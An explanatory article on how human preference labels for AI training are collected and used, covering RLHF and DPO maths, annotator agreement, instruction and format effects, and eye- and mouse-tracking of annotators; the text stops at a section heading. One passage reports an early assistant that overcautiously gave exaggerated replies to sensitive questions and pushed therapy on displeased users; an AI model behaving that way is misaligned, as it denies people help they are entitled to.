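# How human preference labels for AI training are formed

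## What a preference label is and how it is collected

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these labels and train their models on them so that the models produce more of what people prefer. The person judging, called the annotator, is usually a paid crowdworker or contractor. Annotators compare the responses on a criterion, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. In the dataset, the response the annotator judged better is called the chosen response and the other is called the rejected response.

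The best-known method of training on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators compare or rank responses. Second, developers combine the judgements wherever several annotators saw the same item. Third, they fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses score higher. The later steps can use only the information contained in the annotators' choices.

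### One annotation, from prompt to stored row

In 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the Helpful-Harmless dataset, one of the most widely used collections of preference labels. In one of its prompts, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The first response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The second mentions mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments, adds that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon", and ends by offering more recipes.

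In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues showed this pair to new annotators and asked which response was more helpful. One annotator picked the mayonnaise response, so that annotator's label marks it as chosen and the marinade response as rejected. The crowdworker who judged the pair for Anthropic three years earlier may have chosen differently.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote the prompts as well as comparing the responses. They chatted with a model about any text-only task. At each model turn, the worker saw two responses, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from there, and a typical one yielded about four comparisons. The instructions included examples of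 good and bad answers, but the researchers mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data.

The workers also recorded how strong their preference was. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, shows the scale with eight positions, from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B, and none for a tie. Workers who found both responses equally good or bad were instructed to press a button near the middle. Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so strong and moderate preferences became identical entries.

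For the harmlessness part of the dataset, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more* harmful response. The response labelled "chosen" in these rows is the one the worker did not pick, so it was judged less harmful than the one alternative on the screen but may still be harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations and classed 43.7% of them as harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a usable answer. In the remaining 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.

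The final record is a row with two texts, labeled "chosen" and "rejected", each of which repeats the conversation up to and including the response. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the dataset has 160,800 such pairs for training and 8,550 for testing.

### How a label trains a model

A row of this kind contains no score. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

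P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

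A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score. During training, the program scores both responses in a comparison, uses the formula to calculate the probability of the annotator's choice, and changes the model's parameters to raise that probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 and the correction is small. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient with respect to the score difference is 2.7 times as large.

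After training on enough labeled comparisons, a reward model's scores can be used to predict which responses annotators will pick. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against choices they had held back from training. When a model was trained only on helpfulness labels, its score differences matched the real frequencies very well, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. This test measures how well a model predicts annotators' choices, so a model can pass it whether they picked the more helpful response or, say, the longer one.

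Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the labels directly. The score in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

r = β · log(π(response) / π_ref(response))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the model as it was at the start, and β is a setting that limits how far the two may drift apart. Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives where this process would end in the ideal case, if the data included the share α of people who prefer the chosen response. The ratio between the probabilities of the two responses would equal the ratio at the start multiplied by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), and the same holds for reinforcement learning with a perfect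 reward model. At β = 0.1, the value that Chehbouni and colleagues used in their experiments, a preference of 0.73 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Even a moderate majority can therefore have a very large effect on what a model writes. A row with one annotator's label does not contain α at all; taken literally it puts α at 1, for which the factor is infinite.

### What is missing from the record

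The row on beef patties shows which response won. Rows like it usually don't show whether the annotator read both responses to the end, how long the reading took, or why the annotator made the choice. De Langis and colleagues point out that most datasets in language processing keep the final labels and leave out the process behind them. They tracked the mouse of the annotator who chose the mayonnaise response and found that the annotator's attention had settled on the phrase about the weapon. This doesn't explain the choice, because the phrase may have amused the annotator, or the annotator may have picked the response in spite of it.

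Some datasets record more than the annotator's choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, includes a written justification for each preference. Testing whether an annotator's preferences are stable is harder, because the annotator has to judge the same pair a second time.

Developers who train on the bare choice have to take a good deal for granted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on whether annotators' answers are preferences at all, find three assumptions in standard practice:

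1. Each annotator has a preference about the responses.
2. The annotation task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, aggregation recovers the true signal.

*Negative-Prompt-driven Alignment for Generative Language Model* (2024) reprints another pair from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, which shows how the first two can fail. A user asks for good recent vampire films. One response offers the "Blade" trilogy and some titles from the 1990s, which are vampire films but not recent. The other offers "The Omen" from 1976, which is about the Antichrist, and "The Night Eats the World" from 2018, which is recent but about zombies. An annotator who knows none of these films has little basis for a preference but must choose anyway. One who knows them all must still decide whether an old vampire film is more helpful than a new zombie film. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about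 the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Their labels would look alike in the dataset even though each annotator judged a different quality.

The third assumption applies even where nobody takes a vote. In the Helpful-Harmless conversations, the person chatting also made the choice, so each pair normally had one label. But the reward model still fits one set of scores to all the workers' choices, which averages over their differences. Other researchers had already disputed this assumption, arguing that disagreement can reflect a real difference in values, and Ghafouri and colleagues concentrate on the first two. They still consider the overall scheme a reasonable approximation if annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort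 those views, and they think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

### Agreement between annotators

A common check on labels is inter-annotator agreement. In its simplest form this is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. Two people who choose between two responses by tossing a coin will still agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, is

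κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

and comes to 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels and graded scales.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor compared with similar projects. They measured this on about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. If the agreement expected by chance is 50%, then 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

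Such a figure is hard to interpret because quite different situations can produce it. Suppose that in every pair, three out of four people prefer the same response. Two annotators will then agree with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or roughly 63%. Now suppose instead that all annotators recognize a plainly better response in 26% of the pairs and guess in the other 74%. They will agree with a probability of 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5, which is also 63%. Every label in the first situation carries some information about what people prefer, while about three quarters of the labels in the second carry none.

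Real data probably contain some of both. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that most pairs in preference data show only a weak preference, because both responses tend to come from the same model. Bai and colleagues noticed that choices became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores. Partly for this reason, they selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by agreement.

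Coyne argues that high agreement is a sensible test when annotators are supposed to match an outside standard, such as the facts or the developer's own policy, but not when they are there to represent a population with diverse views. High agreement also cannot establish validity, the degree to which a label measures what it is meant to measure. For example, two annotators who always pick the longer response will agree perfectly, whatever criterion they were given.

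### Human labels in 2026

Human annotators now share the work of judging responses with AI models and automatic checks. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used AI feedback for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Automatic checks suit tasks with a verifiable result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Lambert notes that developers can also build preference pairs for such tasks without an annotator, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a reply that follows an instruction to write in lower case with one that ignores it.

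According to Lambert, developers use human preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Hired annotators provide only some of these labels. ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website for comparing models, started selling such comparisons to businesses and reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months, in 2026. Experts may also write the better answer themselves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs from September in which an expert wrote the chosen response in 91% of cases and models wrote the rejected responses. The label in such a pair partly records who wrote the text, so a reward model could learn to tell experts' prose from a model's.

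Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the leading laboratories still give to human labels. Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of the training that follows the initial stage, and describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Laboratories normally keep the resulting detailed instructions private. OpenAI was an early exception when it published its instructions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, but it later took them down.

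## How instructions, task format and working conditions shape the judgement

A label depends partly on decisions the developer makes before the annotator sees any response: which criterion to name and how to explain it, how to present the responses, whom to hire and what to pay. Researchers have tested the effects of some of these decisions by changing one and comparing the resulting judgements.

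### One word, several criteria

Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can disagree even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose one annotator always picks the more informative response and another always picks the more supportive one. If the same response is both more informative and more supportive in half of the pairs, the two annotators will agree 50% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0, the same as if both had chosen at random, even though each of them would repeat every label if they judged the pairs again.

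Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, call what they want to measure a construct and the question they measure it with an indicator. An indicator has measurement invariance if it works the same way for different groups of people. In the example, "helpful" lacks measurement invariance because it stands for two constructs. Showing annotators the same items again can't reveal this, as Ghafouri and colleagues explain, because each annotator has a real and stable preference, but not about the quality the developer meant. A developer could personalize the chatbot if people want different things from it, but should rewrite the question if they only understood it differently.

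One way to find out how annotators understand a question is to conduct cognitive interviews, a method from survey research. The interviewer asks people to put the question into their own words or think aloud while they answer it. An annotator who preferred the mayonnaise response could explain what "more helpful" meant in that case. Such interviews take time, so they usually cover only a few people.

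Differential item functioning analysis is a statistical method for finding the same problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to HarmBench, a test of whether AI models refuse harmful requests. The 21 OpenAI models passed 86.6% of the items on average and the 11 Anthropic models 88.9%. This difference isn't evidence of a flaw in the test, because one company's models may be better at refusing. The analysis therefore compares models from the two companies that have equal overall ability. If they pass an item at different rates, the item measures something besides the ability to refuse.

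Psychometricians also test for differences between raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls this differential rater functioning and describes its traditional use, checking whether examination judges favour certain groups of candidates. For preference labels, one could compare, say, nurses and programmers whose helpfulness ratings are equally generous overall. If the nurses still rate a comforting reply without advice a full point higher, the two groups probably apply different standards to it. Interviews would be needed to find out whether the nurses understand "helpful" differently or just value comfort more. The method also requires several items per construct and a record of who gave each label, and it can miss differences in interpretation that occur equally in every group.

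### Whose standard the annotator applies

Annotators may know what "helpful" means but not whose idea of helpfulness to apply. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of the annotator's role. On the extension account, annotators stand in for the developers and judge new cases as the developers would. On the evidence account, their judgements are evidence of something the developers want to find out, either a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or the views of a community, such as whether people find a word offensive. On the authority account, annotators act like a small legislature. They decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because they represent the public. A lone crowdworker cannot do this, so the account requires a random or representative group whose decisions the developer agrees to be bound by.

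Each account calls for different instructions and gives disagreement a different meaning:

| Account | Instruction that fits it | What disagreement means | How to combine the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Someone misjudged what the developers want | Majority vote; developers may overrule it |
| Evidence of facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Someone is wrong | Majority vote |
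| Evidence of a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The community may be divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | People want different things | A fair procedure, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Majority voting helps with factual questions because annotators' errors tend to cancel. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five annotators this rises to 84%. When the developer wants to know what a community thinks, however, voting discards some of that information. If 70% of people find a joke offensive, the recorded label is "offensive" and the 30% who disagree disappear from the data.

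Developers often mix the accounts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences". They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a chat room and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. All of this fits the extension account. But in their general instructions, the researchers asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that an annotator couldn't tell from this whether to apply company policy, public opinion or a personal view. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement in many datasets and calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators.

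More detailed instructions would reduce the confusion, but they would also limit the annotators' own judgement. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth compare the collection of preferences to survey research. They object that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. The resulting labels reflect a narrow set of norms, although people often describe them as human preferences. On the extension account, annotation should work this way, but on the authority account this defeats its purpose, because the annotators no longer decide anything.

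### Two sets of guidelines

Few guidelines for annotators are public. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Two sets of guidelines from research papers give very different instructions for the same criterion.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the crowdworkers, though they discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for looser quality control. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, leave much less to the annotators. They must rate helpfulness from 0 to 3 and ignore safety, ethics and any effort to discourage harm. A response that is irrelevant or contributes nothing gets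 0. A response with some helpful information but no critical detail gets 1, and simple refusals should rarely get this rating.

If a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, clear and complete instructions count as very helpful under the *Safe RLHF-V* guidelines, and a short refusal does not. One of Anthropic's workers could have reached the same verdict or could have decided that helping a burglar does not count as helpful. Labels made under strict guidelines are easier to interpret, but they also reflect whatever is in the rules. Under the *Safe RLHF-V* guidelines, responses that lack depth and detail score 0, so an annotator who marks down short answers may only be following instructions.

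Instructions can also have unplanned consequences. At one stage, Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. This didn't surprise them, because workers in the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the models never learned, beyond the first turn, what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like. Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

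### Changing the question and training the annotator

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, measured how much wording and training can change people's choices. They used a driving game on a grid, where they could calculate the value of every move. Participants first learned the scoring rules: a move on ordinary road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Then they compared pairs of paths, most of which were three moves long.

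There are at least two sensible ways to compare such paths. Partial return is the sum of the points scored along the way. Regret is how far the moves fell short of the best possible play. A car that turns away from the destination to collect three coins scores 0, while a car that drives straight towards it over three empty squares scores −3. The detour has the higher partial return, but the direct route has the lower regret. Since everyone had learned the same scoring rules, a difference between groups would show that people were using the rules differently.

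In the experiment on wording, nine people in each group judged 50 pairs. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards judging by regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the expected result of a path, including how good a position it ended in, but choices shifted significantly towards regret instead.

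Training had a stronger effect. Each group of ten people learned to calculate one of the two measures, and their choices then followed it significantly more closely than an untrained group's did. Training in partial return carried over to a second game with different rules, but training in regret, which is harder to calculate, did not, and the people who received it reported more trouble concentrating. Following a measure more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. In the first game, the one learned from the choices of people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly.

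The experiments involved small groups playing a game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the two measures mostly vanishes when people compare single chatbot responses. The size of the effects therefore can't be applied to chatbot data. But the experiments show that a few words in the question can change the labels people give, even when they have the same knowledge of what is valuable.

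### What annotators disagree about

For text, the best evidence on why annotators disagree comes from two datasets in which several people judged each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual judgements from MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. It includes the items with the highest disagreement, which the usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out. The paper counts a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one saw more than a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

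The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten sources of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have more than one source, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
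| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes and defective output | 14% | 24% |

In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

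Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes. This is plausible for poems and recipes, but the researchers inferred the reasons from the texts and didn't interview the annotators. When three of the researchers classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, they also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Length, the most frequent source of disagreement, can divide annotators for more than one reason. Two annotators who differ over a 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces may have different tastes, or they may share tastes but disagree about whether "better" means more thorough or more convenient.

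### Rating one response or choosing between two

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the influence of the task by changing its format while keeping the data and annotators the same. Thirty-three members of a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, with two annotators per pair. In one format, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked the better one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. They did the two tasks at different times. The instructions were deliberately vague, asking them to judge "quality".

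Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that choices between two responses are more reliable than ratings. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the choices. Developers usually collect choices because they consider them more reliable.

They also turned each annotator's two ratings into a preference and compared it with that annotator's direct choice. The two matched in 60% of cases, while two different people who both chose directly agreed in 59%. Many of the mismatches were mild. In 88% of cases, the two answers either matched or included at least one "no preference". Some mismatches would probably have occurred even if the format had stayed the same, because people don't always repeat their own judgements. Having annotators repeat one of the two formats would have shown how many.

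The format also changed which items annotators disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other. If ambiguity were mainly a property of the texts, the overlap should have been much larger. A developer who removes "ambiguous" pairs may therefore be removing pairs that were difficult only in the format used.

### The same words read and heard

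*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Some participants read both responses to a prompt, and others heard a speech program read them aloud. Each response received about nine ratings from readers and nine from listeners, on a scale from 1 to 100. The two groups preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 exchanges.

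This is close to chance, but part of the gap is noise. The reliability of a single reader's rating was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means that ratings differ only because the responses do. Averaging the ratings of k readers raises the reliability to

k × 0.24 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.24)

which is 0.49 for three readers and 0.74 for nine. Even a second panel of nine readers would thus have picked some different winners, especially in close pairs, and readers and listeners did agree more often when the preferences were strong. The formula also shows how little a single judgement contains, although many preference datasets have only one per pair.

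Other differences suggest that listening did affect the judgements. Longer responses got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% stronger among readers. Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners can't skim a response or see at a glance how long it is. In their written explanations, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", and readers more often used "detail" and "response". The winning response also differed between the groups in 68% of the exchanges that made sense only with the preceding turn, compared with 35% of the others. Both groups gave higher ratings to whichever response came second.

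### Pay, expertise and fatigue

Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set pay to work out at $15 an hour. One of the two companies that managed annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Translated, guarantees active annotators at least the local minimum wage, limits new sign-ups so that there is enough work, and lets annotators appeal against bad reviews. None of the three projects compared different rates of pay, so they don't show how pay affects the judgements.

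Developers don't always hire for subject knowledge. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first crowdworkers were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chosen largely because they were the most prolific. All were in the United States, and more than 70% had a university degree. Hiring this way may be enough for judging fluency or tone, but it is riskier for judging factual accuracy. On Coyne's evidence account, judging accuracy requires expertise, and Zhang and colleagues point out that annotators can have difficulty detecting errors.

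Time pressure also encourages snap judgements. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people worked faster as the session went on, while their average ratings stayed the same. The researchers took this as a sign of practice and consider sessions of up to an hour acceptable. However, a stable average is weak evidence that people remained careful, because a tired annotator can give the same mix of ratings to the wrong responses. The participants also judged only 20 harmless exchanges each, which is far less demanding than a full day's work on disturbing material.

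In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress changes what annotators prefer. For example, rested annotators might prefer a measured reply to an effusive one 60% of the time, and strained annotators 40% of the time. If a quarter of the labels came from strained annotators, the dataset would show a 55% preference for the measured reply. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Agreement checks may not help either, because colleagues under the same strain can shift in the same direction. This is so far a hypothesis without measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator had seen earlier.

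### Annotators who use chatbots

Some annotators have a language model do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, the platform Broukhim and colleagues used, reported using language models for open-ended questions. This finding applies more directly to the written justifications that some datasets collect than to choices between two responses. The rate may be lower for those choices, because each takes a single click and there is less writing to avoid. But an annotator can still paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict, and the dataset will then contain an AI's judgement labelled as a human preference.

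Researchers have tried to stop annotators from using chatbots by disabling copy and paste, showing prompts as images and explicitly forbidding chatbots. These measures reduce chatbot use but don't eliminate it, and common quality checks do little to detect it. Broukhim and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who preferred a nonsensical response to a coherent one, but any current chatbot would pass that test. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human annotators did. Annotators who rely on chatbots may therefore look unusually reliable, and a developer who selects for agreement would keep them.

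## How researchers record what annotators read

Preference labels don't show what annotators read, so researchers borrow methods from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They film the annotator's eyes with a laboratory eye tracker or a webcam, or they blur the text and record how the annotator uncovers it with the mouse.

### What the eyes do during reading

When people read, their eyes jump from place to place along the line and rest in between. The jumps are called saccades and the rests fixations. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, give typical figures for English. A saccade moves the eyes forward seven to nine letters and takes 20 to 35 milliseconds (ms), during which the reader sees almost nothing. A fixation usually lasts 150 to 500 ms, with an average of 200 to 250 ms. Readers need to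 keep moving their eyes because vision is sharpest only within about one degree of the point they are looking at, which is a strip of roughly six letters for 20-point type at a distance of 60 cm.

About 10 to 15% of saccades are regressions, which move the eyes back to an earlier word. Readers never look directly at about 30% of words, and they skip "the" about half the time.

Researchers turn the sequence of fixations into measures for each word or text. First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word. Total reading time is the total duration of all fixations on the word, including those after the reader returns to it. Word coverage is the percentage of words in a text that the reader paused on for at least a set minimum time.

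### The laboratory eye tracker

A laboratory eye tracker lights the eye with infrared light and films the eye with a high-speed camera. The pupil appears dark because most of the light that enters it doesn't come back out, while the cornea, the clear front of the eye, reflects a bright spot. When the eye turns, the pupil moves in the picture, and many trackers measure its position relative to the bright spot.

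The tracker needs calibration to translate these positions into places on the screen. The annotator looks at a series of dots in known locations, and the software uses them to estimate where every other eye position points. Each person needs a separate calibration because heads, eyes and postures differ, and a new one after moving around much. The experimenter then measures how far the predictions miss dots in slightly different places. Single dots between trials show whether the error has grown. Schotter and Dillon recommend keeping the error below the width of one letter, because only a space separates one word from the next. A good laboratory tracker with an error of half a degree misses by about 1.4 letters of 20-point type, so the recorded position is usually still inside the right word.

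Two research groups have used eye trackers to record people judging chatbot responses. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, and He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 38 for the GREAT dataset in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*. Both groups used trackers that take 60 samples per second. *Dual Input Stream Transformer for Vertical Drift Correction* (2024) gives 1,000 samples per second as the typical rate in reading research. At 60 samples per second, an average fixation contains about 13 samples, and its start and end are each uncertain by up to 17 ms. This is imprecise for a single word, because many of the effects that psycholinguists study are only 5 to 25 ms, but averaging over many words and readers reduces the problem.

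The tracker produces a list of fixations with screen coordinates and durations. To find the words at these coordinates, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran text recognition on screenshots, drew a box around every word and assigned each fixation to the nearest box. They discarded fixations too far from the text, as well as the first fixation on each response, which usually fell on the cross participants had to look at before the response appeared.

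A more serious difficulty is vertical drift, in which the recorded gaze slides up or down during a session until the software assigns fixations to the wrong line. This can place a fixation in a different part of the response, whereas a small horizontal error only moves it to a neighbouring word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues assumed drift whenever a fixation landed on another line and further right than the previous fixation, and moved it back to the nearest word on the earlier line. This makes sense for ordinary reading, because readers jump left to start a new line. But an annotator who is skimming may jump down and to the right, and the correction would make this look like steady reading along one line.

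The researchers also used the cross to correct misalignment. If the tracker placed a participant's gaze slightly above the cross when the participant was looking at it, the researchers could shift the following fixations down by the same distance. They kept the shift if it brought the fixations closer to words on average. Those words could still be the wrong ones, since moving every fixation by exactly one line would barely change the average distance.

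He and colleagues removed 83 of 570 pairs because the reading time was extreme, the tracker had captured too little of the gaze, or the participant had rated the texts too late. They also asked participants to keep still and chose texts that fit on one screen, with an average of 65 words. In both studies, participants read the two responses one after the other, so the recordings can't reveal how annotators look back and forth between responses shown side by side.

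### The webcam

Annotators can take part from home using a webcam. The camera films in visible light, typically at 30 frames per second, and software estimates the gaze from the image of the face and eyes. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues calculate how precise this method is in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*. WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser, has an average error of 4.17 degrees. At 60 cm from the screen, this is about 4.4 cm, or more than 12 letters of 20-point type. Reducing the error to 1.4 letters would require type so large that a line held only three or four words. Software that analyses stored video has achieved an error of 2.4 degrees, but it requires researchers to keep recordings of people's faces.

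Serrano-Carot and colleagues tested a more accurate browser program, Labvanced, by recording 42 readers with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time. The letters were very large, about 1.5 degrees wide. Horizontal errors averaged 0.25 degrees because leftward and rightward errors largely cancelled out, but their standard deviation was about 5 degrees. Vertical errors averaged 3.5 degrees.

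The researchers then looked for a reliable effect from reading studies, that people look longer at rare words than at common ones. Each sentence contained one of two words of equal length, such as "chatty" or the more common "social". The laboratory tracker showed the effect on these words. The webcam data showed a similar difference but were too noisy to establish it until the researchers included all the other words in the sentences. The webcam also gave much longer times. Its average total reading time for the common words was 522 ms, compared with 299 ms for the laboratory tracker, probably because the software misses small saccades in the noise and merges the fixations on either side. In a further experiment, people used their own webcams at home, and the effect was still detectable, although the data were much poorer.

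In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used WebGazer to record where crowdworkers looked as they chatted with language models and rated the responses. They named the dataset IFLLM. Workers calibrated WebGazer in every session. The website displayed responses in large type with wide line spacing and logged, about every 0.1 seconds, which character the worker seemed to be looking at. The researchers required an accuracy of at least 70%, checked how much of the gaze fell inside the response boxes and how much of the text each worker had viewed, and read the workers' summaries of their conversations. After these checks, they removed 24 of 83 workers and 9.4% of the tasks. Given WebGazer's usual error, the logged character will often belong to the wrong word or line, so such data are better suited to showing which response a worker was reading,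 or roughly how far down, than which word.

### Blurred text and a cursor

Software can record the exact position of a mouse cursor, but the cursor doesn't usually show where someone is reading. Kirsh and Joy (2020) found that few web users move the cursor along the sentence as they read. In Chang and colleagues' data, the cursor followed the gaze only weakly on short responses, but much more closely on longer ones because workers had to move it into the text box to scroll.

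Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, get around this by blurring all the text except a small region around the tip of the cursor. The reader has to move the mouse to reveal the words, and the browser records its path. A pause of the cursor on a word stands in for a fixation. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), which uses the same method, calls the result "reveal time" to make clear that it comes from the mouse and not the eyes.

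De Langis and colleagues built the method into an annotation page for PreferRead, the dataset that includes the mayonnaise response. They recruited 300 people online and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and ten pairs of responses. Each page showed a prompt and two responses side by side, averaging 356 words in total. The laboratory studies displayed much less text at once and had far fewer participants.

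Using the mouse to reveal blurred text makes reading less natural. In a pilot study with 68 participants, 20 commented on the mouse tracking. Seven of them complained, mainly that it slowed them down, but eight liked it, and some felt that the small window helped them concentrate. That could also be a problem if it makes people read more carefully than annotators normally do. Blurring also prevents readers from glimpsing upcoming words before looking at them, as they normally would. The length of each response remains visible, so annotators can react to it without revealing any words.

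### From a mouse log to a score for each word

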